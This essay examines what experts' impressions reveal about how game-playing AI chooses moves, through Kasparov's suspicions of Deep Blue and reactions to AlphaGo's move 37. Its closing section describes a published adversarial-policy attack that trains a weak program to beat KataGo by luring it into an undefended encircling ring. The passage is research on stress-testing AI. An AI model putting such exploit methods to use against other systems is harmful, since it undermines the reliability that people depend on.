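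Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, explains the idea with a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a crime. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints make guilt no more likely. In the chess case, screening off means that:

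P(looks ahead | workings and impression) = P(looks ahead | workings)

Someone who has read Deep Blue's published design learns nothing more about whether it searched by hearing how its moves struck grandmasters, no matter how many were impressed or how eminent they are. Their impressions may still help an inspector decide which of several thousand log entries to read first.

After an inspection, an expert's impression adds no evidence on the questions that the inspection settles, but it can still matter on others. A probe that finds a future move in one layer of a network doesn't show whether the network uses it, and an impression could still be weak evidence about that. A log also may not show whether the sacrifice was good chess, so an inspector who is a weak player may still want to ask the grandmaster.

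If the grandmaster reads the log herself and concludes that the program looks ahead, she should not treat her conclusion as separate evidence, because it is based on the log and she would be counting the log twice. Weatherson argues that it would also be a mistake to avoid this by letting her conclusion replace the log as her evidence, and that a number of popular views about disagreement depend on this mistake. A listener should likewise go by the log, unless he can't read it and has only her word for what it contains.

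### Good evidence of quality, poor evidence of mechanism

The same impression can be strong evidence that a move is good but weak evidence of how the machine found it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of strong moves and 10 per cent of weak ones impress the grandmaster. Her impression then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the move being strong.

Suppose also that in difficult positions, programs that look ahead find a strong move 90 per cent of the time, while programs that rely on heuristics find one 60 per cent of the time. If the grandmaster reacts only to how strong the move is, the two kinds of program will impress her with these probabilities:

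With look-ahead: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.73

Without look-ahead: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.52

Her ratio on the question of mechanism is 0.73/0.52, or 1.4. Becoming a better judge of chess would hardly raise it. If she never misjudged a move, the ratio would reach its maximum of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, because her opinion depends on the kind of program only through the strength of the move. To do better, she would have to react to something else that differs between the two kinds of program, such as the kinds of mistake they make.

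A strong move would be good evidence of look-ahead if heuristic programs almost never found such moves, but playing chess doesn't teach anyone how often they do. A grandmaster's sense of which moves are strong has held up over thousands of games in which she lost points for bad judgements. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein treat such feedback as a condition for skilled intuition, and she may never have had comparable feedback on her sense of what goes on inside a program.

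### The case for deferring and the case against

Someone who can't play chess has an obvious reason to defer to someone who can. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* surveys philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, who think that where experts can be identified, laypeople should set aside their own assessment and believe what the experts say. An ideal thinker might give their own view a little weight, but people tend to overrate their own judgement, so they may end up with more true beliefs if they give it none.

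Lackey objects that complete deference would require people to accept even an obviously absurd claim if an expert made it. *Preemptive Authority* replies that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so outrageousness alone is not a reason to reject one, and that a layperson who defers can still reject some of them on other grounds. Worsnip points out that the objection is also weaker when nearly all the experts in a field agree, since many scientific truths sound absurd to outsiders.

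These arguments assume that the person is an expert on the question being asked. Worsnip distinguishes having the public status of an expert from having a reliable record of being right. A world chess champion has both when the question is whether a move is good, but may have only the status when the question is how a program chose it. Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts make pronouncements outside their own field.

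The case for deference therefore supports believing the grandmaster about the sacrifice and the engineer about the code. It doesn't support giving the grandmaster's view of the mechanism more weight than the likelihood ratio of her impressions warrants.

#### When experts split

If two experts contradict each other, a layperson can't defer to both. Goldman suggests that the layperson can still compare their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their past records. Someone who can't follow the technical details may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. This is some sign of greater expertise, although a well-rehearsed debater can give the same appearance. The number of supporters is weaker evidence if they didn't reach their views independently. Credentials are a form of agreement too, because people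 award them partly on the basis of shared beliefs and methods.

Worsnip reports Huemer's view that laypeople should suspend judgement when experts are widely divided. If the experts can't work out the answer from the available evidence, a layperson is even less likely to. This is good advice while both sides have only the machine's output to go on, but it is no longer compelling once someone can examine the machine's internal workings.

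Opposite impressions also do not always cancel out. In the original invented example, praise multiplies the odds by 1.5 and indifference multiplies them by 0.25, so one independent reaction of each kind would lower the listener's probability from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.

#### When experts have a stake in the answer

An expert with something to gain may say the same thing whether or not it is true, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason to give a favourable conclusion less weight when a company has paid for the study, though it doesn't prove that money distorted anyone's judgement, because companies may choose to fund studies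 of drugs they expect to do well.

The developer of a program may profit if people believe it understands, and a researcher who has spent twenty years on a rival approach may lose standing. An expert who speaks against their own interest deserves more attention, since they had a reason to say the opposite. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to allow for. Members of a research community may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding, and Goldman notes that outsiders will have trouble detecting this.

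#### Checking the record

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can have. Laypeople can check some of that record themselves, because some claims that only experts can assess at first become easy to check later. In 2000, only people with the right training could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Claims about the inside of a program are similarly hard to check until someone publishes the code or the logs.

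A listener could therefore test the grandmaster by showing her games played by thirty unfamiliar programs, asking her which ones look ahead, and comparing her answers with the code. The share of heuristic programs that she wrongly said look ahead would be an estimate of the second percentage in her likelihood ratio, which would otherwise be a guess.

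## The argument that no machine would play such a move: Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov had played many chess computers before he met Deep Blue, and he believed he knew how they chose their moves. In 1996, and again in 1997, the machine played a move that didn't fit. Both times his reasoning came to this:

1. Chess computers never play moves of this kind.
2. Deep Blue has just played one.
3. So something other than an ordinary chess computer chose it.

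Kasparov argued that no machine would play certain moves that Deep Blue played, so something else must have been behind them. In 1996 he took this to be a new kind of intelligence, and in 1997 he suggested that it might be a person. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But he based the claim about what machines would play on the machines he had met, and Deep Blue was much faster than those. Deep Thought, which he beat in 1989, examined at most two million positions a second, while the Deep Blue of 1997 averaged about sixty times as many.

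### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. In the opening game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could easily take it. Kasparov later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" in *Time*. It broke up his pawns and opened the board while his king was somewhat exposed, and he wrote that he might have played it himself. He saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but his instincts told him that it probably would. Because he thought computers couldn't judge the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure, he concluded that he was facing "a new kind of intelligence". He lost the game. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat's (1997) report on the rematch, notes that no world champion had previously lost to a computer under tournament conditions.

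Kasparov later learned that the machine had calculated as far as the recovery of the pawn, six moves later. Six moves by each side is twelve plies, about as deep as the 1997 version searched every sequence in three minutes. The 1996 version was slower, so it may have reached that depth only because it searched forcing lines further than others. Kasparov's explanation is plausible, although he doesn't give his source for it. Calculation would have been enough to produce the move, but the 1996 chips could also recognise about 6,400 features of a position, which may have contributed.

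The second premise was therefore false. Deep Blue had found a sequence that won the pawn back, as computers routinely did. Kasparov thought he had seen a player give up the pawn for long-term advantages, which looks the same on the board but which computers didn't do.

Kasparov wrote that he felt reassured once he knew this. He avoided giving the machine anything definite to calculate towards, such as a pawn to win or a king to attack, because without a goal it played aimlessly. At one point he changed the order of moves in a well-known opening so that the position no longer matched the machine's database, and it failed to find a good plan. He won three of the remaining five games and drew two, to take the match 4–2. Unlike his earlier sense of a new intelligence, his new belief about the mechanism let him predict how the machine would behave in positions it hadn't yet faced, and he could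 test those predictions by steering the games towards such positions.

### Two quiet moves in 1997

IBM's team came to New York for the rematch with redesigned chips, more than twice as many as before. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue played White, and after 35 moves it had the better position and an obvious way to win material. It could move its queen to the square b6 (written 36.Qb6), where it would attack a bishop and help to win pawns. According to The Independent's chess column, everyone expected this move.

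The grandmaster John Nunn explained the drawback in notes that Albert Silver (2015) reprints in *Deep Blue's cheating move*. White would win two pawns, but its queen would end up at the edge of the board. Black could then push a pawn in the centre, opening lines for his own queen and bishop and giving him real chances. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5), then put its bishop directly in front of the pawn that Black wanted to push (37.Be4). The two moves won nothing immediately, but they left Kasparov with no active plan. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, later spoke of "an incredibly refined move".

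Nunn was surprised too. He noted that most programs took the pawns immediately. He asked whether very deep analysis or some subtle programming explained Deep Blue's choice, but did not pursue the question.

Kasparov, who had lost the game, went further. Schaeffer and Plaat report that after game 3 he told the audience he was stunned by the machine's play in game 2, and suggested that human players might have been making its moves. He repeatedly said he knew how computers played chess. He couldn't see how a machine could find the bishop move, which he thought only the world's top players could find, and then allow what he called an easy draw at the end of the same game. According to a news report from the match, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, when asked directly whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he replied that "there were things in this match well beyond my understanding".

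Two weeks after the match, Kasparov explained the same play differently in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*. He wrote that the machine had refused a short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger", and that its makers might deserve a Nobel Prize. Within a month, he had attributed the same moves to a hidden human and to a revolution in computer science. Both explanations depend on the premise that no ordinary chess program would play this way. They leave out an ordinary program that was faster and had more chess knowledge than the ones he knew. Such a program would astonish him about as surely as a hidden grandmaster would, so his astonishment is almost no evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

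Kasparov's point about the missed draw is a better argument, because it concerns a pattern rather than a single move. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the pattern by the depth of the search. They write that Deep Blue could search far enough to see the consequences of the bishop move, but the draw was a few plies too deep. A program with a limited search depth can play superbly when the important events fall within that limit and blunder when they are just beyond it. They also point out that Kasparov missed the draw himself.

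### What the design accounts for

One rule that shaped game 2 gave partial credit for a rook behind a pawn that could capture. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, describes how the rule originated in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Beginners' books advise players to put their rooks on open files, but the opponent can then exchange the rooks, and the advantage disappears. Joel Benjamin, the team's grandmaster, showed the engineers that it can be better to keep the file closed, line up the pieces behind the pawn and open the file when it suits the player. The engineers added a bonus for having that option.

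Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was critical in game 2. From move 25 Deep Blue had both rooks on the left-hand edge of the board, behind a pawn that could open the file by capturing. Kasparov had to be ready for this on every move, and Hsu thinks the strain wore him down. The rule explains this build-up better than the moves that shocked Kasparov. The pawn exchange on move 36 opened the file, so the rule's special bonus for the rooks was no longer needed. The designers also don't say which moves the rule decided.

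Other parts of the design bear more directly on the decision to leave the pawns alone. Kasparov thought of computers as materialistic, and most of them were. In game 6 Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn, which left it two pawns' worth of material behind. Hsu recalls that the program still scored itself about a pawn ahead, because it valued the danger to Kasparov's king at three pawns. When an International Master tried the same position against commercial programs, they all took a pawn back, gave up the attack and lost. Deep Blue could let king safety outweigh two pawns, and 36.Qb6 offered White two pawns in return for trouble near its own king.

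Campbell and colleagues also tested how far ahead the search looked in the position where Deep Blue played 37.Be4. They used a smaller version of the machine, with 24 chess chips instead of 480. In its deepest search, it followed some lines to an estimated 29 to 39 plies, or 15 to 20 moves by each side. They don't say which move it chose. Still, the test shows that the long-term consequences of a quiet move were closer to the search's reach than Kasparov had assumed.

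Finally, the machine had a rule for taking extra time. Before each search it set a normal target, roughly the time remaining divided by the number of moves still to play. It went past this target in three situations:

- The score of the best move had fallen by 15 points or more since the previous depth. In the logs a point is a hundredth of a pawn.
- The search was in the middle of finding out that the best move was worse than expected.
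- The search was in the middle of finding out that a rival move was better than expected.

Deep Blue could then keep searching until it had used about a third of its remaining time. A move that looks good until a deeper search reveals its drawback will trigger this rule. The machine often took some extra time but used the full allowance only once in the 1997 match, on a move that Campbell and colleagues don't name.

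### What the logs show about move 36

Accounts of Deep Blue's long think in game 2 differ. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, say the machine spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. They say the leading move changed many times and the queen move to b6 "failed low", meaning that its score fell below what the program had expected. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, reads the published logs as showing almost seven minutes on the pawn exchange, one move earlier. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue -- Part II*, reports a talk in which Hsu said the machine had been examining the pawn exchange alongside the queen move throughout. The exchange reached the top of the list only when the program rejected the queen move at the last minute.

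The queen could have gone to b6 on either move, which may be how the two moves became confused. Hsu was comparing the queen move with the pawn exchange, so he must have meant move 36. More importantly, the accounts agree that the program preferred the obvious queen move until a deeper search lowered that move's score, and then played something else. This is how a search program with an extra-time rule should behave.

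The logs don't show what the program found wrong with the queen move. When Price asked, Hsu said he didn't know. The logs were basic and didn't record what all the chess chips were doing, and the rules had barred him from using the terminal during the game to find out. Rerunning the search might not have reproduced the result.

The logs contain a fuller record of another surprising move from the same game. On move 26 Deep Blue advanced a pawn on the king's side (26.f4), although its attack was on the other side of the board. Nunn, a grandmaster, called the move stunning, and none of the home programs he tested found it at tournament speed. Albert Silver, who prints the log, comments that Deep Blue never considered anything else, but the log shows that it did. At a depth of ten plies the program ranked a bishop retreat first, at 0.45 of a pawn against 0.41 for the pawn advance. At eleven plies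 the pawn advance led by three hundredths of a pawn, 0.46 to 0.43, and then time ran out.

#### How far to trust IBM's records

Kasparov asked for the logs during the match, and IBM officials agreed to place a copy with a neutral party. Some printouts were circulating by May 1998, when Hsu dismissed another programmer's reading of them. IBM published the complete logs only in 2000, after it had retired the machine. Benjamin, commenting under Albert Silver's 2015 article, attributed the delay to indifference. He said that Kasparov had seen the logs immediately after the match, and that they show every move Deep Blue played as its first choice just before it moved.

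This last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because an operator who watched the screen and stopped the search when a good move was on top would have left the same record. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the operator would still have needed the program to find the move. Another commenter objected that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them. IBM had a motive to protect the result, since its share price rose by more than four dollars after game 2.

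The logs are still better evidence than the moves alone. They record hesitations, changes of preference and bad mistakes. A forger would have had to invent these for game after game and make them believable to other chess programmers. But the logs came from a company with an interest in the answer. A reply to Price's report mentions that Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who built the chess machine Belle, sat at the terminal during the match as an outside observer. His presence makes interference during the games less likely, but it doesn't rule out later changes to the logs. The delay in publishing the logs is poor evidence of cheating, because a company that hadn't cheated might also have kept them private if it saw nothing to gain by publishing them.

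### What later programs prove

If no machine would choose 36.axb5, later chess programs should reject it. Several people have tried them on the position:

| Date | Program | Search | Choice on move 36 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fritz, Hiarcs | Not given | Queen move, winning pawns | Nunn, in Silver |
| 2006 | Fritz 9 | 21 hours, 75 billion positions | Queen move | Mader |
| 2006 | Shredder 9 | 47 hours, 66 billion positions | Queen move | Mader |
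| 2015 | Komodo 8 | 2 minutes, 0.7 billion positions | Pawn exchange | Silver |
| 2015 | Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 | Not given | Pawn exchange | Silver |

Mader found his results odd because he estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions on this move, fewer than either of his programs, and he assumed that newer programs evaluated positions better. But Fritz had come closer to Deep Blue's play than its first move suggests. After about 40 minutes, its predicted line had White follow the queen move by exchanging a pair of pawns, returning the queen to the square it had just left and putting the bishop on e4. Shredder's score for the queen move fell from 1.39 pawns to 0.52 as its search went deeper. Mader's argument also has the same weakness as Kasparov's, since it concludes that a program couldn't have done something because some other programs didn't.

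Corbit's *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* quotes Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, as saying that after 24-hour searches one version of Crafty chose the pawn exchange and another chose the queen move. The choice depended on how heavily the program weighted king safety against an extra pawn. It also matters less than it seemed to in 1997. Komodo 8 gives White a similar advantage after 36.Qb6, as long as White then plays the bishop move instead of taking the pawns.

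These tests show that a program can choose Deep Blue's moves, but not that Deep Blue chose them without human help that afternoon. The evidence for that is the logs, the machine's design and Thompson's presence at the terminal. The suspicion of a hidden human began with the belief that no program could play the moves. Since a program can, the moves are no longer a reason for suspicion, and anyone who still suspects IBM has to rely on how the company behaved.

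The same argument had misled an expert before. Hyatt recalls that at the 1986 world computer championship, Hans Berliner accused Hyatt's team of cheating because no program would give up a bishop for a knight "for nothing". Berliner was a very strong player who had built a leading program, HiTech. But the exchange had created a dangerous pawn, which HiTech eventually failed to stop. Thompson later announced that Belle would have played the move too.

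Kasparov withdrew his suspicion in his 2017 memoir *Deep Thinking*, writing that he "was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology". His reason was that commercial programs on standard computers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves within five years, and that the one on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds. Mader's tests suggest that five years is too short for the pawn exchange, which two leading programs still rejected after nine years. Kasparov based both his suspicion and his apology on what other programs could do. Murray Campbell, who worked with Hsu on Deep Blue, had already said in 2005 that computers of the day could replicate practically every move Deep Blue had played, given enough time (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, 2006).

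### The resignation

Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue moved a rook to a6 on move 45. The next day his team told him that he could have brought his queen to e3 and drawn by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. He thought about it for five minutes before agreeing. He explained in *Time* that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not miss such a defence.

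The log for the rook move shows that Deep Blue had missed the defence. After 192 seconds it scored its position at 1.62 pawns ahead and predicted that Kasparov would exchange queens. The line it printed does not include the defence. In the first game of 1996, Kasparov had underestimated how far the machine could calculate. This time he overestimated it and resigned as a result.

People still disagree about whether the defence draws. According to a TalkChess forum discussion, on the night of the discovery several people used every computer they had to convince everyone else that it did. After four seconds, the chess program Komodo 8 lowered its estimate of White's advantage to 0.40 of a pawn and gave a line that ends in repeated checks. A reader of Albert Silver's article replied that the same program, at a search depth of 25 plies, finds a way for White to escape the checks, and that Black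 could hope only for an endgame a pawn down.

According to *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, another forum discussion, Kasparov now thinks the position was lost. One contributor, Lyudmil Tsvetkov, agreed, but others did not. Tsvetkov's version of Stockfish rated one possible endgame as a seven-pawn advantage for White, while another contributor's copies of Stockfish, Komodo and Houdini all rated it equal. If Kasparov is right, he lost nothing by resigning, but only by luck, because he had relied on a calculation that the machine never made.

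### A random move in game 1

On its 44th move in the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook to d1 for no apparent reason. It was already losing, and the game ended a move later. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so a fail-safe picked one at random. Silver published the story in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell suggested that Kasparov may have misjudged the machine because it did not occur to him that a bug had caused the move. Kasparov denies that the move affected him.

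Campbell makes two claims here and is a much better witness to the first. He helped write the program, so he was in a position to learn that it had a bug. However, a contributor to *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion, doubted that any chess programmer would include a random choice. The second claim is about Kasparov's thoughts, which Campbell is judging from the outside. Kasparov knows more about them, but he has a reason to deny that a bug fooled him.

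Evidence from the time supports Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1 and say that Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. Soon after the match, he wrote that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and that game 2 had created the enigma he never solved. He may still have puzzled over the rook move on the evening of game 1, but nothing he published at the time suggests that it troubled him.

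Press accounts have confused the two games. The online discussion quotes one that goes straight from the glitch to Kasparov's panic in game 2, and readers could easily conclude that the move he thought too human for a machine was random. The game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* show that the rook move came in game 1, when Deep Blue had Black and lost. The pawn exchange and the bishop move came in game 2, when it had White and won. In his story, Campbell does not attribute either of them to a bug.

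If Kasparov did take the rook move for deep calculation, he was following a rule that usually worked for Deep Blue's builders. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that a move often upset the team, who assumed it came from a bug. After a long investigation, they would find that every other move lost or made the position much worse. By the end, a strange move was almost always a good one. The builders could find the exceptions because they had access to the program.

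In game 1, Deep Blue also weakened the area around its own king, an odd choice that Hsu traces to a mundane cause. Shortly before the match, the team had raised the values for king safety so far that they hit a ceiling, and the program could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. Hsu says the choice looked bad but also annoyed Kasparov.

### What Kasparov got right

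Kasparov was right that the moves in game 2 were strong and that the programs he knew would not have played them. Campbell recalls that Deep Blue beat the commercial programs of 1997 so easily that the team stopped testing against them. Schaeffer and Plaat thought few people would identify White as the computer if the game were used as a Turing test.

He was also right to suspect that human judgement had shaped the play, although people had built it into the program before the game began. Benjamin had supplied the idea of lining up rooks behind a closed file. The program also drew on 700,000 grandmaster games, and in the opening it gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with good results. The rules allowed the team to change the program between games, and a person decided whether to accept a draw.

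The Independent's columnist made the opposite mistake when he wrote that Deep Blue had worked out the doubling of its rooks from first principles. A grandmaster had taught the machine's designers to reward doubling rooks.

The "human sense of danger" is harder to assess. Deep Blue represented the safety of its king as a number that affected its choice of move. This number, or Black's attacking chances further down the search tree, probably lowered the score of the queen move on move 36. But Hsu could not say what had lowered it, and the surviving record doesn't show the cause.

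Hsu's interviewer also read him a remark of Kasparov's that comes closer to explaining how the machine played. Kasparov had said that the team "succeeded in converting quantity into quality". Hsu gave a similar account of what happens when a simple program searches deeper. If a program is designed only to favor capturing pieces, a deep enough search will lead it to pin enemy pieces, fixing them in place in front of more valuable ones, because the pin wins material a few moves later. An observer would credit the program with knowing what a pin is, though its code might contain only the rules of chess and the value of each piece.

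## The argument from a surprising and beautiful move: AlphaGo

Kasparov suspected that a human was secretly helping Deep Blue because it had played moves he thought only people could find. Go professionals, by contrast, drew a conclusion about AlphaGo from a move that seemed unlike anything a person would choose. AlphaGo played it in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, and went on to win.

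According to this argument, a machine that only copied people or only calculated would not have found this move, which was both good and unlike human play. So AlphaGo must be creative, or must have had an insight into the position that people lacked.

Go professionals can judge well whether a move is unusual, because they have studied thousands of games. They can usually tell whether a move is good, though less reliably when it is unusual, since they have seldom seen what follows from it. But playing Go doesn't teach them what moves a program can produce by copying or calculating, and the conclusion that AlphaGo understands Go depends on that.

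### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A stone on the third line from the edge is good for securing territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth has more influence on the centre.

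A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually replies by extending along their own line, which secures the territory underneath, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. Players normally make a shoulder hit on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, so each stone the opponent adds secures about two points. AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, where each added stone secures about three. Conventional teaching held that this gave the opponent too much territory.

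Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had relayed the wrong point. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and had since advised its developers. He said it was not a human move and that he had never seen a human play it, and he kept calling it beautiful.

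Lee stated the argument most clearly, in an account that Google DeepMind quotes. He said he had thought that AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The commentators first suspected the move was a mistake and later admired it, without learning anything new about how the program worked. By then they had seen more of the game, and AlphaGo was winning. If it had lost, some of them might still have thought the fifth-line stone was an error. Their admiration was therefore partly a reaction to the result, which was evidence of the program's strength but little evidence of how it chose its moves.

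### How the search overrode the policy network

AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict human moves, and it gave this one a probability of about 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who led the research, later looked up the figure. A program that always played the move its policy network rated most probable would have played something else.

AlphaGo considered the move anyway because of the bonus, u, that its search adds to each move's average result, Q. Silver and colleagues give the full formula for the bonus:

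u = c × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + N)

As before, P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of tries so far, while c is a constant set to 5. Since the bonus grows with the total number of simulations, a long enough search will try even a very unlikely move.

Suppose that results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and that an untried move starts with a Q of 0. A natural-looking move has a probability of 40 per cent and an average result of 0.1, while a strange one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With these invented figures, the search compares them like this:

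| Total simulations | Simulations of the natural move | Q + u, natural move | Q + u, strange move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 90,000 | 60,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

By 90,000 simulations the strange move has the higher total, so the search tries it. If the value network and the quick play-outs return a bad result, the search will leave the move alone for a long time. If they return a good one, Q rises and the search keeps coming back to the move. If the strange move ends up with more simulations than any other, AlphaGo plays it.

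AlphaGo therefore found move 37 entirely by calculating with probabilities, as Lee had originally believed. His new belief may also be true, depending on what he meant by "creative". If a creative player is one who produces new and good moves, the game record is enough to show that AlphaGo was creative. If creativity excludes probability calculation, the published design shows that AlphaGo was not creative. Under the first definition, a player can be creative and calculate probabilities, though Lee treated the two as incompatible. Fan Hui may likewise have been right that the move was beautiful, even though nothing in the formula measures beauty.

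### What "1 in 10,000" measured

Google DeepMind says move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This wording is loose, because the figure is an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. It isn't AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, or the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, which also depended on the program's search.

The version of AlphaGo's policy network that Silver and colleagues describe learned from about 160,000 games between high-ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. Most of these players were strong amateurs rather than professionals. If the network assigned a move a low probability, that meant these players rarely made it in similar positions.

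People also play rare moves more often than the figure suggests. If 200 of the legal moves in each position had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would choose one of them about 2 per cent of the time, or three times in a game of 150 moves. Nearly all of these would be bad, so move 37 stood out because it was both rare and good. Rarity alone doesn't show that a move is beyond people, since Lee won the fourth game with a move to which Google DeepMind gives the same probability of 1 in 10,000.

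KataGo, a later open-source program created by David Wu, helps show why move 37 was surprising. It learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games. Its policy network is also trained to match the results of the program's searches, so a move that once took a long search to find can become one of the network's first suggestions. One recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before searching. AlphaGo's policy network rated the move so low because it was trained on games by people who didn't play that way.

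AlphaGo needed a search to find the move, while KataGo's network suggests it immediately. Lee would have seen the same move either way, which undermines the idea that a surprising move reveals a special kind of thinking.

### Later verdicts on the move

KataGo's analysis also supports the professionals' view that the move was good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer analysis of the game, KataGo would have played one other move first and then, after the reply, played where AlphaGo did. This evidence is not fully independent, because KataGo uses much the same methods as AlphaGo and may share some of its errors. But KataGo is far stronger than any professional, and it learned without AlphaGo's games.

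Engine analysis gives less support to claims that the move won the game. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal, and Hassabis calls it decisive. He writes that it showed incredible foresight, because the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later. Wu, a programmer and strong amateur player, reports that modern programs' estimates hardly change over move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good.

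Wu also doubts that the move is hard to find because it requires deep calculation. The likely continuations are fairly obvious, but a player has to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next fifty to a hundred moves. He doesn't think anyone, even a computer, could settle this by calculation alone. AlphaGo's value network had learned from a great many games which kinds of position tend to win, and it rated positions with the stone there slightly higher. If Wu is right, AlphaGo did not foresee the position a hundred moves later. A stone that faces the centre has many chances to become useful, and people looking back will notice the one that happened.

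AlphaGo was still doing more than copying, because its value network responded to something about the position that most human players had undervalued. Admiration of the move can't show whether the network represented, say, the stone's effect on the centre. Testing that would require probes and patching.

### Move 78 and the collapse

Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth, AlphaGo had built a large area in the centre when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78. Admirers called the move "God's Touch". AlphaGo replied badly, and Lee won.

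During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but had only come to realise this around move 87. He then explained that by words like "realise" he meant only the output of the value network, which had been around 70 per cent at move 79 and plunged at move 87. Hassabis was using the same language as the spectators, but he could read the network's output and say exactly what his words referred to.

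Players dispute whether Lee's wedge was sound. In 2018 an amateur ran the position through Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successors. Before the wedge, Leela Zero put Black's chance of winning at more than 80 per cent, and its search of about five million simulations never included the wedge for White. After the amateur played it, Leela Zero gave the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83. Two copies of the program then played the game out from there, and Black won. A stronger amateur pointed out that Black could have refuted the wedge immediately by threatening the stone from below, which neither AlphaGo nor Leela Zero did, and that some commentators had found this reply during the game.

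Move 78 may therefore have been unsound and still the best practical choice, because AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly. Some players have suggested that Lee had begun to sense AlphaGo's weaknesses by the fourth game. Lee said afterwards that move 78 was the only move he could see. People praised moves 37 and 78 in much the same terms, but later analysis has supported move 37 much more strongly. Professionals' admiration is good evidence that a move is striking and difficult to answer, but weaker evidence that it is sound.

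After its estimate of its chance of winning fell, AlphaGo played several moves that simply lost points. Programs that maximise their chance of winning commonly fail in this way, because they aren't designed to keep the score close. Once every sensible line seems to lose, they may give their highest estimates to crude threats that work only if the opponent ignores them. The amateur who tested Leela Zero found the collapse so odd that he wondered whether DeepMind had let Lee win for good publicity, though there is no evidence that it did. Kasparov had also inferred human involvement from a machine's moves, but in his case because the play seemed too good.

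AlphaGo used the same search and networks to choose move 37 and its moves at the end of the fourth game. An observer might have credited it with a profound grasp of Go after seeing only move 37, or with none after seeing only the end of the fourth game.

### Beating a program that beats everyone

By 2022, KataGo was far stronger than any human, and professionals used it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies.

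The first attacker exploited a technicality. It got KataGo to pass when KataGo seemed far ahead, which ended the game at a point where the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues blocked this and trained another attacker, which found a more interesting weakness. This attacker leaves a small group of stones as bait, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend it, and the attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

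This attacker is a terrible Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned a beginner's ranking over 2,300 games on a public server. Yet it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, which is enough to beat the best humans. Even when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 36 games out of 50.

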